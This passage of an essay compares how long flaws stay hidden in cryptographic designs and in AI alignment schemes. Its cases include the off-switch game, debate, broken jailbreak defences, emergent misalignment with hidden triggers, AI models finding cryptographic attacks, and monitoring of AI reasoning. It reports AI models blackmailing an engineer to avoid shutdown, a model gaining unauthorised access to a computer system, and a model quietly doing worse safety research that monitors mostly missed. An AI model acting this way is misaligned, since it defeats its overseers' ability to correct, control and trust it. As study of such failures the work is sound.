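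In cryptography, the stricter rule would have helped in one case and hurt in another. Anyone following it would have dismissed the suspicion about the seeds of the NIST curves, and in October 2026 Anthropic's model Claude traced those seeds to an ordinary random number generator, drand48. But anyone applying the rule strictly would also have dismissed Dobbertin's 1996 warning about MD5, because he had not found a collision in the full function. People who waited for that collision would have lost eight years, until 2004, and those who waited for a forged certificate would have lost another four.

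### Whether a small flaw ruins everything

One unchecked condition in OCB2's proof allowed forgeries that always succeeded. Neural networks seem to tolerate small faults better. Commenters who side with Pope point out that changing one bit of a program can crash it, while removing some of a language model's internal numbers at random makes little difference.

But Coral's imaginary program would also pass any number of random tests. The commenters' observation shows that a network can survive random damage, not that it will behave well on inputs that somebody, or the model itself, has selected because they cause trouble.

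Pope replies that a system should be judged by whether it avoids the situations that would corrupt it, rather than by whether its resistance is perfect. Enough pain or exhaustion would make any person behave badly, but nobody concludes from this that all people have bad values. A person with good values tries to avoid being tortured into betraying them, and Pope thinks an AI could similarly protect itself from manipulation.

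He also suggests training several models and having them check each other, to turn a method that works 99% of the time into one that almost always works. If three models each have an independent 1% chance of bad values, all three will have them one time in a million. But if a single mistake in the method causes every failure, all three will fail one time in a hundred, and checking them against each other won't reveal the problem. Yudkowsky had made the same point about hidden keys, arguing that hiding seven on one disk is little safer than hiding two, because whoever finds a way to read the disk can probably read them all.

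Errors in preference data that affect only a few answers will probably do limited harm, and here Pope's side has the better argument. But a mistaken assumption in the training method affects every model trained with it. Tolerance of error could also delay the discovery of flaws, since developers have less reason to look for them in a system that behaves well.

### Whether developers can repair a failure

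Designers can usually replace a broken cipher, even if it takes years. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, took a similar view of AI in a debate that Pace quotes, saying developers would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way of correcting an AI's objective when it behaved badly. Pace replied that this works only if nothing powerful exploits the flaw first. By the time a government notices that its computers are insecure, an intruder may already be inside them.

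A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it centrally, which is easier than removing WEP from millions of devices. VeriSign made a similar central change when it stopped signing RapidSSL certificates with MD5 within a day. But a company can't recall a model that others have downloaded. Some harm in cryptography is permanent too, because a new cipher doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded under the old one.

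Shah hopes that AI systems will first fail in ways that are not catastrophic, so that developers learn what to look for. He said he would be much less hopeful if AI could suddenly become far more capable instead of improving gradually. The harm therefore depends more on whether a failure can be repaired than on how long it takes to discover. A flaw that stays hidden for two years could be worse than MD5's if nobody can correct it by the time it is discovered.

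Even a warning we survive helps only if people act on it. elspood found that support from an organisation's leaders predicted its rate of security defects better than anything else. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. But companies often lose little from a breach, because their customers suffer most of the harm. elspood's example is TJX, whose share price soon recovered after the theft of its customers' card data. AI developers could ignore warnings for the same reason if their models mainly harm others.

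### Who reviews alignment schemes, and for how long

In a NIST competition, cryptanalysts get a complete specification, several years to study it, and a chance to build their reputations by breaking something. Debate has been public for roughly as long as ML-KEM, eight years compared with nine, but we can learn little from the years alone without knowing how many qualified people spent them looking for flaws.

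Expertise in the field may not be enough to qualify someone as a reviewer. Dai's department employed three professional cryptographers, none of whom specialised in attacking that kind of random number generator. The attack that broke SIKE used a theorem that few cryptographers knew. A reviewer of debate may need to understand complexity theory, machine learning and how human judges make mistakes, and few people are likely to know all three well.

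Secrecy at AI companies makes reviewers even scarcer. The companies publish only part of what they know about their training data and methods, so outsiders often test the finished model without seeing how it was made. This is the closest counterpart in alignment to WEP's lack of reviewers, and it means flaws take longer to find.

Ordinary users partly make up for the shortage. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company's pre-release testers can't find every flaw that users later do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. This harms users but makes flaws easier to notice. However, ordinary use could never have exposed the flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, and it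 is equally uninformative about an alignment flaw that appears only in rare circumstances or only in a more capable model.

Developers also have no proven alternative to use while reviewers examine a new alignment scheme. A company that distrusts a new cipher can use AES. Dai points out that philosophy has no such "standard libraries", and alignment has no scheme with a record like that of AES either. A developer who wants to release a model must therefore either use a scheme with a short record or wait.

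### Whether the object stays fixed

Cryptanalysts who attack AES today are attacking the same cipher that Daemen and Rijmen submitted in 1998. But AI developers keep applying their training methods to larger models, new data and new tasks, so nobody can be sure how well years of test results from earlier models apply to the latest one.

The difference could be large. If the chance of a flaw is 50% at the start and reviewers take five years on average to find one, ten years without a reported flaw reduce the chance to 12%. If the model has changed so much that only the last two years of review count, the chance is still 40%.

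Pope expects most of the evidence to carry over. He argues that improvements in AI's abilities have usually worked well with existing alignment methods, and he expects the remaining problems to be ordinary engineering. MIRI expects methods that work on today's systems to fail on systems much more intelligent than people. Both views are extrapolations. Past experience supports Pope's view, but it comes from models less capable than those MIRI expects to cause trouble.

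If MIRI is right, reviewers may be unable to demonstrate some flaws because the systems that would reveal them do not exist yet. Needham and Schroeder's protocol had a milder version of this problem, since it may have been sound until people used it on networks with dishonest users. But Dolev and Yao could describe a dishonest user on paper and reason about what that user would do. Researchers find it much harder to describe a mind more capable than their own in enough detail to test a training method against it.

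When a company trains a new model, it can also drop a method that has done badly, whereas RADIUS still depended on MD5 decades after its design. Replacing models often should shorten the delay in removing known flaws, but it also leaves less time to study each model.

### The strongest part of a secure system

Cryptographers work on the best-understood part of security. Schneier (2026) explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that designers can define algorithms and protocols precisely and analyse them, and he thinks cryptographers have become fairly good at it. But, he writes, "math has no agency; it can't actually secure anything". Somebody has to turn the math into software, run the software on a computer, connect the computer to a network and let people use it, and each step adds weaknesses.

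The mathematics also gives the defender an advantage. Adding one bit to a key slightly increases the work of encrypting a message but doubles the work of trying every key. Training on preferences has no comparable setting. Developers can collect twice as many human judgments, but nobody knows how much that reduces the chance of a serious flaw.

A trained model therefore resembles the software, networks and users around a cipher more than the cipher itself. This makes serious flaws more likely than one would expect from the break rates for ciphers, but not necessarily slower to find. Schneier describes computer security as a fast arms race in which people discover new vulnerabilities all the time. Anderson's rule for large programs is that many bugs surface quickly and a long tail of others does not. That pattern may fit alignment better than a single flaw hidden for seventeen years.

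Some researchers hope to make alignment more like mathematics, because a valid proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions are true. The experience of elspood suggests that this will leave gaps. After years of trying to make whole classes of web vulnerability impossible, elspood found workable ways to do so for only about 80% of them.

Most alignment schemes have no proof, but good test results can inspire the same misplaced trust that the proof of OCB2 did. A developer whose model passes every test may dismiss an odd result as a fault in the test.

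## How long flaws in alignment techniques have gone unnoticed

Alignment research is young, but researchers have already found flaws in its mathematical proposals, in defences against malicious inputs and in the training of released models. Researchers found most of these flaws within three years, and the main exception was in the oldest proposal.

### AIXI and the choice of programming language

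AIXI, Hutter's design for a reward-maximising agent, is an alignment scheme only in a loose sense, because it describes ideal behaviour rather than a method for making an AI act as its developers intend. But alignment theorists often reason about AIXI, and Hutter proved exact theorems about it that others could examine.

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a prior probability, which is higher for environments with shorter programs. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the environments that fit what it has seen so far. Hutter published the design in 2000 and proved in 2002 that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

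The length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for a system that only makes predictions, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it can matter a great deal for a system that also acts. For any policy a computer can follow, however foolish, some language makes AIXI almost certain that departing from the policy will bring zero reward forever.

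Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and AIXI gives this punishing environment about 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, since it can yield at most 1 in the remaining 1% of cases. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01, and so never gets evidence that the punishment isn't real.

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal was true, but it didn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always presses the same button.

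These results narrowed the claims for AIXI without refuting the design. AIXI is optimal only relative to a language, and nobody knows which language is right. The discovery came thirteen years after the theorem and fifteen years after the design. But specialists had known of a serious limitation for five years by then, because Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

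### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled why a robot might let people switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Its objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who knows the plan's value will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 6 on average, which gives the robot a reason to leave the off switch alone.

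In August 2017, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* criticised the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes as typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice without them. A month later, Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* questioned the more basic assumption that the programmers had made no errors.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so the robot then prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, more than the human could ever gain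 from one.

Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot sees more value in carrying on than in shutting down. Carey then tried several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can gain 0.9 on average. But a robot that can avoid the switch will do so, and the game becomes a losing one again.
- If they give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it also shuts down when it is working properly.
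- If they pay it exactly what it would lose by shutting down, the result depends on trifles. The robot accepts the switch if avoiding it has a small cost, and avoids it if doing so brings a small benefit.

The original theorems still hold for a robot whose model of human wishes has no errors, but Carey objects that people need an off switch precisely when other safeguards have failed. As with WPA2, the proof was correct but didn't cover the dangerous case. The flaw was found after only ten months, and Carey noted that Soares and colleagues had described similar difficulties in 2015, before the game existed.

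### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and in 2020 Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a flaw that they couldn't fix. They had been running debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge, and had already found and fixed several simpler problems. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose its most convenient meaning. They fixed this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement.

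The harder problem concerns arguments that contain an error neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has none, and offers two steps:

1. It has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.

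The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't say which without finding out where the factors lie. The honest argument relies on a test that detects composite numbers and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with a vague complaint against it, and any single step the judge checks will almost certainly look correct.

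Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. Physics questions, such as one about icebergs, worried them more. They could construct misleading arguments for every physics question they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones. An honest argument could also have dozens of steps, any of which might be wrong.

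Checking every step would defeat the purpose of debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may solve a problem by a short route that people can't follow, while the argument they can follow is too long even for the AI to write out. Debate was supposed to let a judge trust the long argument after examining one path through it. The 2018 theorems implied that this would work, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust essentially only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

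*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) repairs debate so that the honest side no longer has to locate the error. One debater divides the question into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first debater must then pick an estimate to dispute. In the RSA-2048 example, the second debater can give both steps a modest probability, and the first can't show which estimate is too low without knowing something about the factors. So a debater can't exploit an error hidden so well that nobody can find it.

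The repair works for arguments stable enough not to depend on tiny errors in the estimates, a condition Li and colleagues later relaxed. Some researchers admire the mathematics but doubt that it shows much about whether obfuscated arguments will be a problem in practice. About five years after the flaw narrowed the conditions under which debate can be trusted, the repair widened them again.

The two-year delay is debatable, because Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem years before. The new finding was that people could regularly produce such arguments in ordinary language. The flaw therefore took about two years to demonstrate, but it was first described sooner.

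### Defences against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input altered to make an AI system fail. For example, changes too small to see can make an image classifier misidentify a photograph. Researchers have published many defences against such inputs, and attackers have tested them several at a time.

In February 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (who had helped break WEP) examined nine defences accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partly, days after the conference announced its acceptances and before it met in April. Most of the papers had been public since their submission in October 2017, so the flaws went unnoticed for about three months.

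Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues repeated the exercise in February 2020 with thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences. All thirteen proved much weaker than their designers had reported. By then, most designers had tried to attack their own defences in the recommended way, but had not tried hard enough.

In October 2025 a larger team, again including Carlini and Tramèr, tested twelve recent defences meant to stop language models from breaking their rules at a user's urging or obeying instructions hidden in a web page or document. The team's attacks got past all twelve, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported failure rates close to zero.

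The 2018 study is the most useful for estimating a base rate because it covered a defined group: the defences at one conference that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker and offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine failed, a far higher rate than the 26% of NIST candidates with a known practical break. In the other two studies, the researchers chose which defences to attack, so their totals may overstate how often defences fail. All three studies show that conference reviewers are poor at detecting such flaws and that skilled attackers can find them quickly.

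### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. They noticed the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour.

Researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that had already received safety training, and trained it further on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers.

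When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code left the model's other behaviour almost unaffected, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned something general about the kind of assistant that would deceive its users. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

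Experts surveyed before publication largely failed to predict the outcome of such experiments, so this is a clear case of a flaw that competent people did not see. The finding was only partly new, because other researchers had shown in 2023 that further training could weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data were harmless. But few people had expected narrow training to alter a model's apparent values.

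Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Training for the test

In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the problem to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations with users. This training had been enough when people mainly used the models to chat, but in the blackmail scenario Claude was an agent that could read email and act on its own.

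Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

To fix this, they first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas much like those in the test. They also tried training it less directly, on conversations where a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

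| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of why | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the model trained on advice did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test had mostly taught the other model to pass that test. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

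Anthropic had used this technique in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* disclosed this weakness in May 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025. Anthropic must have known earlier, since it had already changed its training methods for Opus 4.5.

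Some of the other methods carried over to unfamiliar situations. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the documents did not describe the test. The improvement also persisted through later training.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on understanding what happens inside its models, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some training data generalise much better than others. But it suggests that seven months after those results, Anthropic still couldn't rely on choosing the right data to make alignment training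 generalise well.

### Errors in the companies' own records

Some failures come from mistakes in carrying out a method and are weak evidence about whether the method itself is sound. But they show how long the people with the best access to a system can miss a mistake.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. The reasoning is most useful for this if training never rewards or punishes it, since otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of this reasoning to the program that assigned rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

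Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. If Anthropic found the error while preparing Mythos for release, it had gone unnoticed for at least two months after Opus 4.6 came out, and for longer since training. Anthropic had already caught a smaller error of the same type in Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that the company should have changed its process then to prevent a recurrence.

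Another incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and found three similar incidents, but missed this one because the search left out some relevant records. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a much wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

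The wrong connection was an operational error, but the models' behaviour also played a part. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both, so the time between those cards and the incidents is part of the removal delay. Like the users of MD5, Anthropic knew of the problems but had not yet got rid of them.

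### Why the delays are short

The table omits the errors in carrying out a method. It dates conversational safety training from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic published early versions.

| Scheme | Published | Flaw | Found | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's optimality claims | 2000–2002 | They depend on the choice of language or hold for every policy | 2015 | A mathematical proof |
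| Off-switch game | 2016 | A robot with a faulty reward function ignores the switch | 2017 | A worked counterexample |
| Debate | 2018 | Neither side can locate the error in a false argument | 2020 | Debates between people |
| Nine defences at ICLR 2018 | 2017 | Seven failed | 2018 | Deliberate attacks |
| Thirteen later defences | 2018–2019 | All failed | 2020 | Deliberate attacks |
| Safety training on conversations | 2022 | It did not prepare models to act as agents | 2025 | Tests by the developer |
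| Safety training on conversations | 2022 | Further training on insecure code can undo it | 2025 | An accident in other research |
| Training on dilemmas like the test | 2025 | It did not carry over to other situations | 2026 | Separate audits |

For every alignment scheme in the table except AIXI, somebody exposed the flaw within about three years. The flaws in Needham-Schroeder, OCB2 and WPA2 each went unnoticed for more than twelve years.

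The defences fell quickly because skilled people attacked them. Each defence came with a claim that an attacker could test on a computer within days, and researchers who broke several at once got a prominent publication. But very few people did this work. Carlini took part in all three studies, and without him and a few others the same flaws might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Nobody had a comparable reason to attack AIXI, and its theorems stood for over a decade even though they were exact and public.

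Other flaws were easy to expose. Carey needed only a single wrong sign to show one, and the weakness in Sonnet 4.5's training appeared once auditors tested situations unlike those in training. Finding such flaws soon is encouraging, but we still don't know whether less obvious ones remain.

The age of the field also limits how long the observed delays can be. Debate is eight years old, so no known flaw in it could have taken seventeen years to find. In the earlier model with equal numbers of easy and hard flaws, those found in the first eight years took about three years to find on average. We would therefore expect the short delays in the table even if many alignment flaws were as well hidden as the worst ones in cryptography.

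These figures also don't put a limit on how long a flaw can stay hidden if it appears only in systems more capable than any yet built. The gap in Claude's safety training is a mild example. In 2022 testers could have studied a chat model for months without learning how it would behave as an agent, because it couldn't yet act as one. Once models could, Anthropic found the problem while it was still training the Claude 4 family, the first it assessed for alignment during training. If later flaws can also be seen as soon as models gain the necessary ability, developers may have time to respond.

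As models become more capable, they can develop new flaws and also make those flaws harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the monitors mostly missed this.

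In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods may work less well on more capable models, though they have seen no sign of this yet. They add that their audits can't rule out situations in which even Opus 4.5, which passed the blackmail test every time, would choose to do something catastrophic.

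## What AI reviewers change

People found nearly all the flaws described so far. Lowe's model checker was a partial exception, but it could search only the small system he had specified. In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in cryptographic designs by reading the specifications and earlier research, devising possible attacks and testing them. If they can do the same for alignment schemes, future flaws may be found much sooner than past ones were.

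### An unused symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers proposed it in 2022 and entered it in a NIST competition for additional signature schemes, which had a June 2023 deadline according to the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed HAWK among the nine schemes in the third round. Anthropic puts the expert review up to that point at two years, but nearly three had passed since the deadline.

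HAWK works with expressions of the form a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ² + …, where the n coefficients are whole numbers and ζ is a complex number whose nth power is −1. The secret key B is a 2 × 2 matrix of these expressions with determinant 1. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose of B. Q gives the lengths and angles of a skewed set of vectors that generates an ordinary square grid in 2n dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find the grid's perpendicular axes.

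Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found. It uses a symmetry of these expressions, meaning an operation that preserves all their sums and products. Earlier attacks on similar problems had used complex conjugation. The new attack replaces ζ with −ζ, which flips the sign of a₁, a₃ and every other odd-numbered coefficient. If τ(B) is the secret key after this change, the attack works like this:

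1. The attacker wants V = B⁻¹τ(B), which captures how the flip changes the secret key. He can't compute V directly, but it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key.
2. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a lattice with only n dimensions, and V is one of its n + 2 shortest vectors. The attacker finds them all, and a simple parity test eliminates all but V and −V.
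3. V reveals a symmetry of the original grid, from which the attacker computes a working key.

Most of the work goes into finding shortest vectors, and it grows exponentially with the dimension of the search.

| Version | Search dimension before | Search dimension now | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
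| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The search dimensions fall by about 40% to 45%, but the exponents in the estimates of the computation needed fall by 28% to 41%. Only HAWK-256, a small version the designers offered as a challenge to attackers, is now weak enough to break in practice. Straznickas and Weis recovered one of its keys in a few hours on a single server.

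Cryptographers had already come close to this attack. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a suitable extra symmetry of the grid could halve the scheme's security. Pulles was on the team that submitted HAWK. In its report on the second round, NIST asked for more analysis of the same mathematical problem, but noted that earlier techniques seemed not to apply to HAWK's number system. HAWK's reviewers had asked the right question without finding the answer, unlike the reviewers of Needham-Schroeder, who never asked what a dishonest user could do.

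Mythos found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The Anthropic researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but small keys were one of the main reasons to choose HAWK. The flaw was found about four years after HAWK was first proposed, and the designers could withdraw the scheme within a day of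 publication because nobody depended on it yet.

### AES and a model that expected to find nothing

Mythos Preview's other main result speeds up the attack on seven of AES's ten rounds by a few hundred times. It does not expose a flaw in AES or threaten the full cipher, because each added round makes the cipher far harder to attack. Fluri and colleagues put the best earlier attacks at about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

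In attacks of this type, the attacker computes an enormous table in advance and then looks up values derived from the victim's encrypted texts. One step of the earlier attack required the attacker to try 256 guesses and look up the result of each. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever guess is right, so the attacker can skip the guessing. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos found ways to save time elsewhere, and the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one.

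At first the model did not search seriously. It reported finding nothing because AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to assume this problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own instructions to require new ideas. After moving on to seven rounds, it still drifted towards simple attacks and proposed switching to another cipher, so the researcher sent three more messages to keep it on the task. It found the fingerprint a few days later.

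The model's initial reluctance was reasonable, since most attempts to improve on the best attacks on AES fail. But it had adopted cryptographers' opinion of where flaws are likely to be, so it would have missed this improvement for the same reason they might. Trust in the proof of OCB2 similarly delayed Inoue and Minematsu.

This affects how strongly an AI reviewer's failure to find a flaw suggests that there is none. In the earlier illustration, half of all flaws are hard to find, and a design has a 27% chance of being flawed after 17 years in which no one has found one. If an AI model with a 50% chance of finding any remaining flaw searches the design and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 16%. If the model stopped searching at once because it treated the design as sound, the chance remains 27%, even though its report may look the same.

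### Results on 191 designs

The HAWK and AES results are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they don't show how often AI models succeed. Fluri and colleagues' benchmark is better evidence of that. It covers 191 designs, including the 183 candidates from NIST competitions. For each design, a model gets the source code and documentation and must write a program that carries out an attack, such as recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the rules allow. The benchmark then runs the attack again with new random keys, so a plausible argument isn't enough to succeed.

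Fluri and colleagues tested five models on the 49 designs with known practical breaks. The weakest, GLM-5.2, broke 32 of them (65%), and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42 (86%). The models may have read about some of these breaks during training. But Fluri and colleagues examined the records of successful attempts and found that models had often used a different weakness or a new variant of the published attack. Models that failed had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before turning it into working code.

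The other 142 designs had no known practical break. Each model broke between six and twelve of them at full strength. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a new attack on SpoC, an encryption scheme from NIST's lightweight competition. The attack recovers the entire 128-bit key after two requests to the key holder. These tests also revealed the false lemma in KINDI's security proof.

The most successful model broke twelve designs. If all twelve were NIST candidates with real design flaws, the share of candidates with a known practical break would rise from 26% to 32%. The true share could be lower, because some attacks exploited code that filled gaps in a vague specification. It could also be higher, because the models did not all break the same designs.

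Cryptographers stopped studying many of these designs once NIST dropped them, so the benchmark mainly shows that AI models can review designs that people no longer have time for. HAWK is better evidence that the models can find flaws that active experts miss.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had led them to such weaknesses. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses "have always existed". The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

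They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the algorithms. They also did not say whether both companies had found the same weaknesses or how much computation an attack would need. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government has not named the algorithms either and that the experts who could explain the situation are staying quiet.

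Outsiders therefore cannot compute a discovery delay. Even if Valsorda is right to suspect 256-bit elliptic curves, the count could start in 1985, when Koblitz and Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography, or in 2000, when NIST published P-256, depending on whether the flaw lies in the general idea or only in certain curves. The end date is also missing, because the flaw has been announced but not described. So far the public knows only that flaws remained in widely used designs until AI models found them.

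The joint statement is unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic released in November, although news of the two arrived within days. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, under the most prominent lattice result, standards such as ML-KEM would gain resistance to quantum computers much more slowly than people had believed if designers increased their key sizes in a certain way. At the sizes now in use, the new attack is far slower than older ones. The group, which includes outside cryptographers, expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It could reach this assessment within two weeks because Anthropic had shown it the results. Most cryptographers have no such access to the weaknesses announced in December.

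AI review may also become less open. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the companies stop AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. Under such rules, the companies might find fewer flaws or keep more of them secret, and outsiders could not tell which was happening.

### Checking what the models find

Mythos took one week to find the AES attack, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, so specialists would probably have been faster. Nobody can check the attack by running it, because it would take 2^89 operations.

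Checking an attack is much easier when it can be run. Anyone can give the HAWK program a fresh HAWK-256 public key and see whether it recovers a working secret key. Mythos also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of texts, but the new one needs fewer than 2^30 texts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not worked out all the details when it announced this attack, but tests on random keys had already made it more confident in this attack than in the AES one.

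Matthew Green, who had worked on the study of Dual EC in TLS, cautioned that even models that are good at producing real results are much better at producing results that only look real. Suppose a model reports 100 flaws, of which five are real. If each report comes with a program meant to demonstrate the flaw, people can run all 100 programs and keep the five that succeed. If each report takes two people a month to check, as the AES attack did, checking all 100 takes more than 16 person-years.

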